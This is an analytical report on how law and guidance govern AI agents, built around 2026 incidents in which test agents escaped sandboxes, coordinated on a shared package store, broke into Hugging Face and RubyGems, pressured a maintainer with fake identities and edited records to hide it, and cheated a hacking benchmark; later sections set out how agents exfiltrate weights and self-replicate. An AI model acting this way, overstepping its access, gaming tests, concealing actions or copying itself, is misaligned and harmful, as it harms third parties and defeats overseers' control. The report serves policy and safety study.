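Suppose that a hidden line on a laundry's web page had told the agent to move the €260. The agencies treat prompt injection as an instruction from an adversary, so this would not be a control incident. They treat the actions of a model with a deliberately planted backdoor the same way. The distinction is sensible, but the hotel cannot apply it until someone finds out what caused the agent to move the money, which requires a record of everything the agent read.

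Cybersecurity law and practice already define incidents to cover threats to information and computer systems and violations of security policy. The agencies distinguish these cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system, from control incidents, which originate from an AI system. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers without being told to. An agent that moved a robot arm without permission would cause only a control incident.

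In its announcement of 20 October, the NSA (2026) summarises the definition more loosely, describing control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" that fall outside the user's intent. An agent that switched off its own monitoring during a sealed test would meet the definition in the document but might not meet the one in the announcement.

The two texts also differ on whom the practices are for. The practices are primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision, and they "may also apply" to deployers. In the announcement, the agencies strongly encourage every organisation that uses SI to adopt them. That would include a hotel that uses SI, although much of the document is written for AI laboratories.

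"Areas for Future Work" also includes "SI Red-Teaming for Critical Systems". Red-teaming means attacking one's own defences to find weak points. The agencies currently advise companies to test their controls with both people and AI, but to use AI only where actions outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems. How to use AI to test the controls around something like a power station is still an open question.

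### Six agencies' advice on adopting agents

The most detailed official advice for deployers is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), which Australia's cyber security centre wrote with CISA and the NSA in the United States and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA (2026) announced its release on 30 April. It is meant for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, who face no penalty for ignoring it.

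The agencies sort the risks of agents into five groups:

- *Privilege*: an agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its credentials.
- *Design and configuration*: an agent system has weak foundations, such as permissions that it checks only at start-up.
- *Behaviour*: an agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, deceives people or follows a malicious prompt.
- *Structure*: a fault spreads through connected agents and tools.
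- *Accountability*: nobody can reconstruct who or what caused an action.

They then set out practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, and identify the intended readers for each stage. The design and development practices are mainly for whoever builds the agent, and the deployment and operation practices are mainly for vendors and operators. This is more useful than a single list because a hotel can go straight to the practices it can apply, though some of these still depend on what the vendor has built into the product.

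The central recommendation is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They should also consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent, or whether they could simplify the task or stop doing it. The hotel's agent probably would not qualify as low-risk, because it spends money without approval. In the agencies' own example of privilege risk, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only once. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took each action.

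Other parts of the guidance fit poorly with this recommendation. The agencies observe that agents increasingly support mission-critical functions in critical infrastructure and defence. They also recommend that high-stakes actions require both a person's approval and agreement among several agents. An organisation that confined its agents to low-risk work would have few high-stakes actions to approve. The agencies presumably expected many readers to go further than they advised, and wanted to limit the resulting harm.

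The guidance also emphasises attacks. It illustrates each of its five groups of risks with a story, and in three of them a malicious person causes the problem. Even the story about behaviour concerns an insider who asks an agent to delete firewall logs. The surrounding text does discuss uninstructed behaviour, such as agents finding loopholes in their goals or misrepresenting their actions to avoid being shut down. But a busy security manager may well remember the stories better than the text and come away thinking mostly about attackers.

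Some of the practices would work even if an agent did not cooperate. For example, a system should refuse access to any agent missing from a trusted register, and an agent should not be able to change its own privileges. Others leave the important decision to each organisation. The agencies recommend "trigger-action protocols" that automatically cut an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, but the organisation has to decide what counts as unexpected. Under the five levels, this is a recommendation to write a trigger, and an organisation has a trigger only after it defines that behaviour.

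The agencies write that security tools for agents have gaps, that the relevant standards are immature, and that rules designed for people do not always transfer well to agents. They also warn that an agent may behave differently when it is being evaluated, which weakens the evidence from any test an organisation runs before deploying the agent. They therefore recommend expanding an agent's access in phases and withdrawing it if the agent fails.

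### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government had already published guidance for deployers. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, launched it at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. According to her ministry's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), it was the first comprehensive guide in the world for businesses that deploy agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote the guide, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and calls it a living document. IMDA released version 1.5 on 20 May and updated the guide again on 5 June.

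Under the framework, an organisation should choose suitable tasks and limit the agent's autonomy, tools and data; decide when a person must approve an action; test the agent and control which services it can reach; and inform and train the people who use it. For the hotel, this could mean a payment card with a €2,000 limit, the manager's approval before any payment, a list of permitted websites, and training for the staff who send requests.

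Human approval is the least reliable of these. MDDI itself warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before. A manager who has approved forty correct bookings may approve the forty-first without reading it. The card limit avoids this problem because the bank applies it the same way every time.

Singapore's agentic AI framework applies to every organisation that deploys agents there, whether it builds or buys them. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. That accountability comes from existing law, so a deployer that follows the framework can still be liable for damage its agents cause.

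April Chin, co-chief executive of the AI testing company Resaro, welcomed the framework as filling "a critical gap in policy guidance for agentic AI". That is fair for deployers, but the framework is not written for a company that trains models and tests them on its own servers. IMDA was still preparing guidelines on how to test agents when it launched the framework, so the first version called for tests before detailed instructions existed.

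### The Berkeley profile and the OWASP list

Two other documents come from outside government. The Berkeley profile of February 2026 adapts NIST's general AI risk framework to agents. It keeps that framework's four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (identify the risks), measure (test for them) and manage (act on the results). It addresses developers as well as deployers, so its audience is broader than that of Singapore's framework, but the university research centre that produced it cannot require anyone to use it.

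The software-security group OWASP published its top ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025. The list is for people who build and defend software. The risks range from attackers hijacking an agent's goals to agents going rogue, and the list suggests defences for each. The six agencies recommend OWASP's material on generative AI for working out the threats to an agent before deploying it.

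A private list like OWASP's can still become binding through a contract. If the hotel's contract with its software supplier requires protection against the ten risks, the supplier owes the hotel that protection. The contract would not help an outsider, such as a laundry whose website the agent had damaged, because the laundry did not sign it.

### NIST's planned standards for agents

In January and February 2026 NIST began work on standards for agents. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expected its AI Agent Standards Initiative to cover security controls, identity, the way agents from different companies work together, and testing. NIST started by asking for information:

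- Comments on the security of agents were due on 9 March.
- Requests to join discussions with the finance, health care and education sectors were due on 20 March, with the sessions planned for April.
- Comments on a concept paper about the identity and authorisation of agents were due on 2 April.

The identity work could matter a great deal to deployers. If agents had their own credentials instead of using the hotel's password, a laundry's website could recognise an agent and limit what it can do, and the hotel could cancel the agent's access without locking out its staff. Pillsbury says the concept paper might lead to a demonstration of how existing identity standards could do this, though that would still be some way from a standard that websites had adopted.

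By the autumn, NIST still described much of its work as yet to be done. On 2 November it announced a report on a workshop it had held on 14 May with more than 400 participants. The workshop covered a wider range of incidents than the October practices, including attacks on AI systems and deliberate misuse. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists plans to update SP 800-61, the agency's general guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents, and to explore new resources for model developers. NIST also plans work on monitoring and evidence, on sharing information about incidents, and on the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users. The announcement gives no dates for these plans.

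NIST's standards would not be binding either, but Pillsbury points out that they often influence what large customers demand from suppliers and what supervisors expect from banks. Because of the delay, purchasing departments and bank examiners have no finished NIST standard for agents to refer to.

### Which roles have duties

On 6 December 2026 the documents had the following force:

| Document | Mainly addressed to | Legal force |
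|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models; deployers for some uses | Binding; the Commission can fine model developers |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Developers of models with systemic risk | Voluntary, as a way to comply with the Act |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Binding; the attorney general can seek penalties |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
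| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks | The company itself | Self-imposed; SB 53 requires large developers to follow theirs |
| US key practices | Organisations that train or evaluate agents | Voluntary |
| Six agencies' guidance on adoption | Builders, vendors and operators of agents | Voluntary |
| Singapore framework | Organisations that deploy agents | Voluntary |
| Berkeley profile | Developers and deployers | None |
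| OWASP list | People who build and secure agents | None, unless a contract refers to it |
| NIST agent standards | Not settled | None; still in preparation |

The specific duties apply only to developers above certain thresholds. These are based on the computing power used to train a model and, in California, also on the developer's revenue, but not on what an agent can access. A small model with the hotel's bank password can lose more of the hotel's money than a very large model without it, yet only the large model's developer would have to report to a regulator. The thresholds use these measures because regulators can check them fairly easily and because the largest models are the most likely source of catastrophic harm. They are a poorer guide to the smaller losses that an ordinary business might suffer.

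A deployer has no comparable duty for most uses of agents. It may have duties under data protection law if the agent handles personal information, and under consumer or financial law if it sells to the public or moves money for clients. These duties can be strict, but they depend on the deployer's business. The firm that built the hotel's agent would have the same duties if it had written an ordinary booking program.

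The operator has the least specific guidance of the three, although it chooses the agent's tasks and bears the consequences of its mistakes. The six agencies advise operators to define legal accountability and ownership of risk in their own policies, but those policies can only assign responsibility within the hotel, not between the hotel and its supplier. Until NIST or a legislature divides the responsibilities between the two, their contract will determine who has to keep the logs, who has to read them, and who can switch the agent off.

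## Agents under test and in internal use

Developers train and test a new model for months before any customer can use it, and may also put it to work on their own code during that time. Many of their legal duties start only when the model goes on sale, but an agent can do harm before it has users. In 2026, agents built on models from four companies broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

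### Where the rules start

The laws have different starting points:

| Point | What happens | Rules that start there |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | The developer begins the main training run | EU duties on systemic risk, in the Commission's view |
| Internal use | The developer's own staff or systems run the model | SB 53's requirements on risk from internal use |
| Deployment | The developer makes the model available to someone else | SB 53's public report on each new model |
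| Market placement | The developer first supplies the model on the EU market | EU duties on systemic risk, in the view of some lawyers |

The sandbox is the main barrier that keeps an agent under test from causing damage. The agent already has a capable model, tools and plenty of computing power, which are most of what it needs to cause damage. Testers often also remove its safeguards to find out the worst it could do.

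### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The most serious case began in the spring of 2026, when OpenAI was training research models in sandboxes. Many of the agents had neither internet access nor permission to communicate with each other, but they could all write to one shared store of software packages. According to a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, on 12 May an agent that could not find a file it needed left a note in the store asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and they came to use the store as a message board.

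By 26 May agents had used the store to reach the internet, partly by following tips on the board. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access at about that time. The leaders who later handled the incident did not know about the board or see why it mattered.

On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They saw that agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff said the test did not need to be stopped.

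The agents had already taken administrator control of the store, and on 4 July their traffic crashed it. The next day responders discovered the takeover, took the store offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. OpenAI put a rebuilt store into service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. On 8 July the agents were back on the internet with a new message board.

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. From 11 to 13 July agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters of servers in under 13 hours.

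Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the attackers had touched its data. OpenAI discovered its own part only because agents were also attacking its systems, which set off another alert on 19 July. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and linked the agents to the break-in. That was nine days after the break-in began and 23 days after the alert of 27 June. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

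The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that were stuck looked for the solutions and inferred that Hugging Face might host them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that most of the agents already had the answer the test required. They carried on because the published version of the grading code also checked how a model had reached its answer. OpenAI's own version did not, so these agents gained nothing from the intrusion.

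One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and paused, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents read the board, described the activity as unethical in their reasoning, and refused to take part.

According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026), OpenAI later confirmed an earlier intrusion, in which its agents infiltrated RubyGems, a public site for sharing code, in May. OpenAI said the agents had used the site only to reach the internet for "harmless tasks", but Ruby Central, which runs the site, stopped accepting new accounts on 12 May and had to delete over 500 malicious files before it reopened registration four days later.

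### The UK institute's test

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In late July it ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks, to compare the networks as tests of hacking skill. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, all between 25 and 28 July.

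In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate with agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

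Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions occurred in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%), and none of 44 with the other five models. These percentages are unreliable estimates of how often each model oversteps, because most of the actions belonged to one line of activity and some agents built on what earlier agents had left.

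AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the first of the 19 actions had happened three days earlier. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

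Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September, separate from the one at AISI. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one incident Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

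Anthropic's instructions made this worse. An agent might hold back from attacking a real company, but it has much less reason to hold back if its operator tells it that every company it meets is simulated.

On 18 September Google announced that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had found information online and guessed credentials that it treated as within the scope of the test. Meta had confirmed a similar case in August, when CNN reported that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing.

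### How far the results carry over

The agents worked under unusual conditions. OpenAI and AISI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking in released models so that they could measure the models' full ability. AISI deliberately allowed internet access, Anthropic allowed it by mistake, and OpenAI blocked it until the agents found a way around the block. Some tasks were impossible or appeared to be. In some of AISI's runs, a badly configured prompt made it appear to the agent that no solution existed within the rules. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and agents that worked for longer were more likely to join the message board.

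After the incident, OpenAI ran its models on ExploitGym with the instructions and software they have in ChatGPT, and found that the rate of attacks on infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This is the best evidence that the results do not carry over directly to ordinary use. AISI also reports no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

But OpenAI's figure applies to OpenAI's own products. The firm that built the hotel's purchasing agent wrote its own scaffolding and instructions, which may restrain a model much less. Even if the hundredfold drop did carry over, an agent that had overstepped in 8% of runs, the overall rate in AISI's test, would still overstep in about one run in 1,250. A popular agent might do that many jobs in a morning.

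The trouble at OpenAI started during ordinary tasks rather than hacking. The agent that left the first note needed a protein database, and another that had tried to get around the internet block a few days earlier was filling in a spreadsheet. Ordinary work can also include impossible tasks. The hotel's agent would face one if it had to arrange a laundry collection for Monday and no laundry could collect that day. AISI found that some agents overstepped even when the task was possible and they had the instructions to solve the challenge properly.

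The incidents therefore provide little evidence of how often agents in ordinary use overstep. They provide much better evidence that an agent can do serious harm before its developer has sold it to anyone. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that drove most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Does the EU's research exemption cover these tests?

The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 6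 December the Commission was still assessing the replies.

The AI Act may not apply at all, a doubt that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised from the start. The Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that developers use for research or prototyping before release. OpenAI's research model fits that description closely. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing a product on the market. He added that experts disagree on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

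The Commission takes the opposite view. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks runs from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The Act's text gives this view some support by requiring providers to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The research exclusion also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. Legislators had planned trials in mind, so an escape from a sandbox fits the exception poorly, although a test with deliberately open internet access comes closer. Research that falls outside the exclusions gets no lighter treatment. A year before these incidents, *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argued that such research must comply with the Act in full, even if the researchers work in the United States.

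The exemption for research before market placement may apply differently to the two OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the intrusion, and OpenAI already sells a version of it, so the exemption is hard to claim for that model. OpenAI could reply that it never sold the version without safeguards. The exemption is a much better defence for the research model. The Commission might therefore have a good case about GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the intrusion, which was the smaller one, but a weak case about the research model's.

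If the Commission wins that argument, it can fine the companies, but some of its other powers would be of little use. For example, ordering a provider to withdraw a model from the market does nothing if the developer never sold it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and moved to another. Pandit wants regulators to spell out the measures they could require, such as limits on internet access until a developer has fixed its safety problems. Timing may also matter, because the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, after the intrusions at RubyGems and Hugging Face.

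The Act's reporting duty has a similar problem. The law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before a provider must report it. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report about RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that, in practice, companies decide for themselves how, when and what to report.

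### What California requires for internal use

SB 53 avoids much of this argument because it explicitly covers internal use. A large developer's published framework must explain how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews those assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively in-house. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

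The law names the risk and requires developers to assess it, and the attorney general can penalise a developer that ignores either duty. Developers decide how to design the sandbox.

The high threshold for "catastrophic" (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage) is a bigger limitation. Nobody has reported harm on that scale at Hugging Face, and nobody died or was injured, so the incident probably did not meet the law's reporting conditions for loss of control or catastrophic harm. It came closer to meeting the condition on deception. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes altered their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from automated graders, but it found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. A prosecutor would also have to prove that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reasonably argue that California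 did not require it to report the incident, which its own technical report calls the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

### The October practices and the Australian guidance

The US agencies wrote their October practices for this kind of work, and they fit OpenAI's timeline well. Under the agencies' definition, a control incident need not affect anyone outside the company, so the takeover of the software store on 26 June would have counted by itself. The agencies advise companies to decide in advance how to respond to particular scenarios. On 27 June, that could have spared the on-call staff from judging whether a message board was serious, if the scenarios had included one. The agencies also advise companies to verify containment before agents resume work. OpenAI made several repairs before it restarted its tests on 7 July, but the agents got out again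 within about a day.

Australia has addressed the same setting more narrowly. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the agency that includes the country's cyber security centre, issued a notice about the OpenAI incident on 24 July. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* followed on 12 November. It is for organisations that test AI for hacking ability or for use in cyber defence, especially when agents have credentials or network access, or run with reduced safeguards. Its key actions include:

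- working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access;
- limiting permissions and using short-lived credentials that the operator can quickly cancel;
- rehearsing an emergency shutdown and making sure that operators can isolate systems.

The second and third both address things that went wrong at OpenAI. Its agents shared one set of credentials for the software store. The shutdown was also slow. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs soon after the alert of 19 July but did not halt all training and use of the research model until 25 July, and it found and shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July.

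The Australian agency also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI had come close to relying only on built-in safeguards. It had not told its agents to avoid real people, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions.

The guidance is voluntary, and its scope excludes the setting where OpenAI's trouble began. It does not cover agents in production, or training runs on spreadsheets or protein data, since those runs do not test hacking ability. A company that followed the guidance only within its scope could secure its hacking tests and still miss the first message board.

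### What OpenAI changed

By the end of August OpenAI had rebuilt much of the environment in which it trains and tests models. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. It was also making these changes:

- High-risk work runs in stronger sandboxes behind two separate layers of network controls, with no direct or indirect route to the open internet.
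- Automated monitors read the agents' reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. No such monitor was running on the tests behind the Hugging Face intrusion.
- Clearer rules set out when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or allow it to restart.

The monitors can also trigger OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity. OpenAI says it pages staff at any hour for alerts such as the breach of a critical security boundary, so an agent that breaks out of its sandbox should trigger the rule. Thirty minutes would have been short enough to interrupt the agents' spread through Hugging Face's systems in July, which took most of a day.

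According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but investigators had improved their monitoring methods in hindsight, when they knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff let the test continue after a correct alert on 27 June.

OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access despite the August changes (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026). Frontier training now runs with no live internet access. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and a model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff. These are OpenAI's own rules, and California can enforce them only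 if OpenAI puts them in its published framework.

### Tests by outside evaluators and governments

Anthropic trained Mythos 5, but AISI was operating it when it tried to deceive a software maintainer. AISI chose the internet access, the prompts and the monitoring. The EU's systemic-risk duties apply to the provider of a model, and SB 53 applies to its developer. Under SB 53, giving a model to someone else mainly for evaluation does not count as "deployment". A developer can therefore hand over a powerful model with its filters off without triggering the law's duties for a release, and the evaluator has no duties under SB 53. Ordinary law, including computer misuse law, still applies to both.

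AISI responded well. It notified GitHub, where the agent had posted its malicious code, before publishing its report, and it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and changed how it designs them, and that it could resume most of its evaluations. The US and Australian guidance recommends similar precautions to any organisation that runs such tests but does not require them, so an evaluator with less money or public scrutiny might do much less.

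A developer could require an evaluator to prove that its sandbox is secure before handing over a model without filters. That would probably help, but it would also let the developer delay a test whose results it expected to dislike. A regulator could set the security standard instead, but it would need authority over both government and private testers. Neither the AI Act's rules for model providers nor SB 53 gives anyone that authority.

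Smaller companies test agents too. The firm that built the hotel's agent presumably tested it before selling it, perhaps with a live payment card. The EU's systemic-risk duties and SB 53 do not apply to that firm because it trained no model. The new Australian guidance does not apply either, because booking a laundry is not a cyber test. The older six-agency guidance covers the design and development of agents, but it is voluntary. If the agent made an unrequested purchase with the firm's money during the trial, the firm would have to resolve it with its bank and probably would not have to tell anyone else.

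## Self-exfiltration and self-replication

When people talk about an AI agent escaping, they may mean any of four different things:

- *Taking the weights*: the agent copies its model's weights from the developer's servers to a machine somewhere else.
- *Leaving without the weights*: it moves its scaffolding and memory to another machine and keeps calling the model over the internet, through somebody's account.
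- *Starting an unapproved copy inside the company*: an agent working in a developer's own systems launches another run of the model there without anyone knowing. Nothing leaves the building.
- *Replicating an open-weight model*: the agent runs on a model that anyone can download, and installs it on more machines.

Most of the rules and nearly all of the security spending concern the weights of private models. The hotel's purchasing agent cannot access its model's weights, so it could exfiltrate itself only without them. If its supplier had built it on an open-weight model, it could also replicate the whole system, including the weights.

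### What a copy needs

To escape, an agent must complete four stages: get access to whatever it will copy, transfer it, find a computer to host it, and keep the copy running.

| | Access | Transfer | Hosting | Staying up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the weights | Permission to read guarded files | A very large file, past network controls | Servers with powerful AI chips | Money or a hacked machine, and a developer that cannot reach it |
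| Leaving without the weights | Its own code, memory and a key to the model | A small amount of text | Almost any computer | An account that nobody cancels |
| Unapproved internal copy | Permission to start jobs | None | The developer's own chips | Looking like ordinary work |
| Open-weight replication | None, because the weights are public | A large download | Servers with AI chips | Money or a hacked machine |

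An agent's scaffolding and memory would fit on an old laptop, but its weights can be too large to run on one. Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, takes up about 119 gigabytes and runs on two data-centre chips that cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. A copy on rented chips therefore needs an income, which the next section examines.

### What agents can do when told to copy

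Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, then at the Alignment Research Center, gave the subject its usual name, "autonomous replication and adaptation". They used it to mean an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles. Britain's AISI later built RepliBench, a set of tests that breaks this ability into parts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists tasks such as opening a cloud account, moving weights past security measures, and deploying a copy that can do the same task.

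In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families. But RepliBench scored each part of self-replication separately, and an agent that can do every part may still fail to combine them.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tests hacking and self-replication together. Researchers at Palisade Research prompted an agent on one server to break into a second server, find the login details, and install a working model and scaffolding there. The second server ran a website with one deliberate weakness. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a request. Agents built on Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT agents had no access to theirs, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B instead.

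| Model behind the agent | Successes | Share of runs without a refusal | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The share without refusals is the better measure of ability, because an agent trying to copy itself would not refuse, and a criminal could reword the request until the model complied. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the figures probably understate what models can do at the end of 2026.

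In a separate trial, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different weakness each time. Each new copy launched the next attack. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first prompt. The researchers then ended the trial, although the last copy could still have continued.

The targets were easy to break into because they had no firewall or intrusion detection and stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. The prompt also told the agent which server to attack. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an expert who described the attacks as a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks rather than "a magical new form of machine life". That description is fair, so ordinary server security would stop much of this.

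The success rate matters less than one might think. Copies multiply if the average copy makes more than one new copy before somebody removes it:

R = n × s > 1

Here *n* is the number of attempts a copy makes and *s* is the chance that each one succeeds. In the weakest result for a third machine in a chain, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 6% of the runs it did not refuse. At that rate a copy needs about 17 attempts to replace itself. A successful replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, so 17 attempts might take most of a day, which is much less than the median of ten days that Air and colleagues cite for a company to detect an intrusion. Copies would therefore spread if there were plenty of servers with AI chips and security as poor as in the experiment, but there probably are not. Air and colleagues think finding such servers is the main bottleneck, and they did not test whether an agent could do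 it.

### What agents do without being told

There is much less evidence that agents try to copy themselves on their own initiative. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests up to late 2025, although success rates on its replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% in two years. In an earlier experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus tried to take its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after further training on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

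In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested agents under more ordinary pressure. They told the agents to keep an online service available on a computer cluster while an automated process kept shutting parts of it down to save resources. The instructions did not mention copying. The agents could add instances to the existing service, which the process would remove again, or set up a separate service, which it would not shut down.

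Of 21 model variants, 18 launched at least one new instance in some runs, but only seven completed the move to a separate service. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in 70% of runs. Some agents made far more copies than necessary. Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded three instances in 90% of runs, and one Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent built a stable replacement, then built another after detecting that the original was still shrinking.

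The agents had been told to take "appropriate measures" to keep the service running, and a human engineer might well have started a backup too, so it is a stretch to call their copying a survival instinct. Outside researchers do not have the weights of Claude or Gemini, so agents using those models must have copied the software that calls the model, not the model itself. The models were also old by the time the study appeared. The study's useful finding is that an agent can make unapproved copies while trying to do its job, with no wish to escape, so a rule that checks for hostile intent would miss this behavior.

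Agents have also broken out of sandboxes without copying any weights, as Claude Mythos Preview did in a test in 2026.

### What the documents require

Practice 1.4 of the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is the best clause on the subject. It recommends that organisations identify, map and restrict the ways an agent could persist or communicate without permission, in internal and external systems. It specifically mentions "channels for creating copies of SI model weights or performing unmonitored model inference". Inference means running a model, so the clause covers an agent that secretly runs a copy as well as one that steals the weights. A neighbouring practice recommends single-use infrastructure, which an operator discards after each task along with anything an agent has hidden there.

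The practice names the risk, and it also counts as a control because restricting a channel works whether or not the agent cooperates. It has no trigger of its own because each organisation writes its own responses.

In addition to the sandbox clause described earlier, the EU Code of Practice treats the exfiltration of weights, by a thief or by the model itself, as a serious cybersecurity breach. A signatory must report such a breach within five days of learning about it. This reporting requirement does not oblige the developer to stop the copy. The AI Act mentions models that copy themselves only in a recital, which helps to explain the law but creates no duties.

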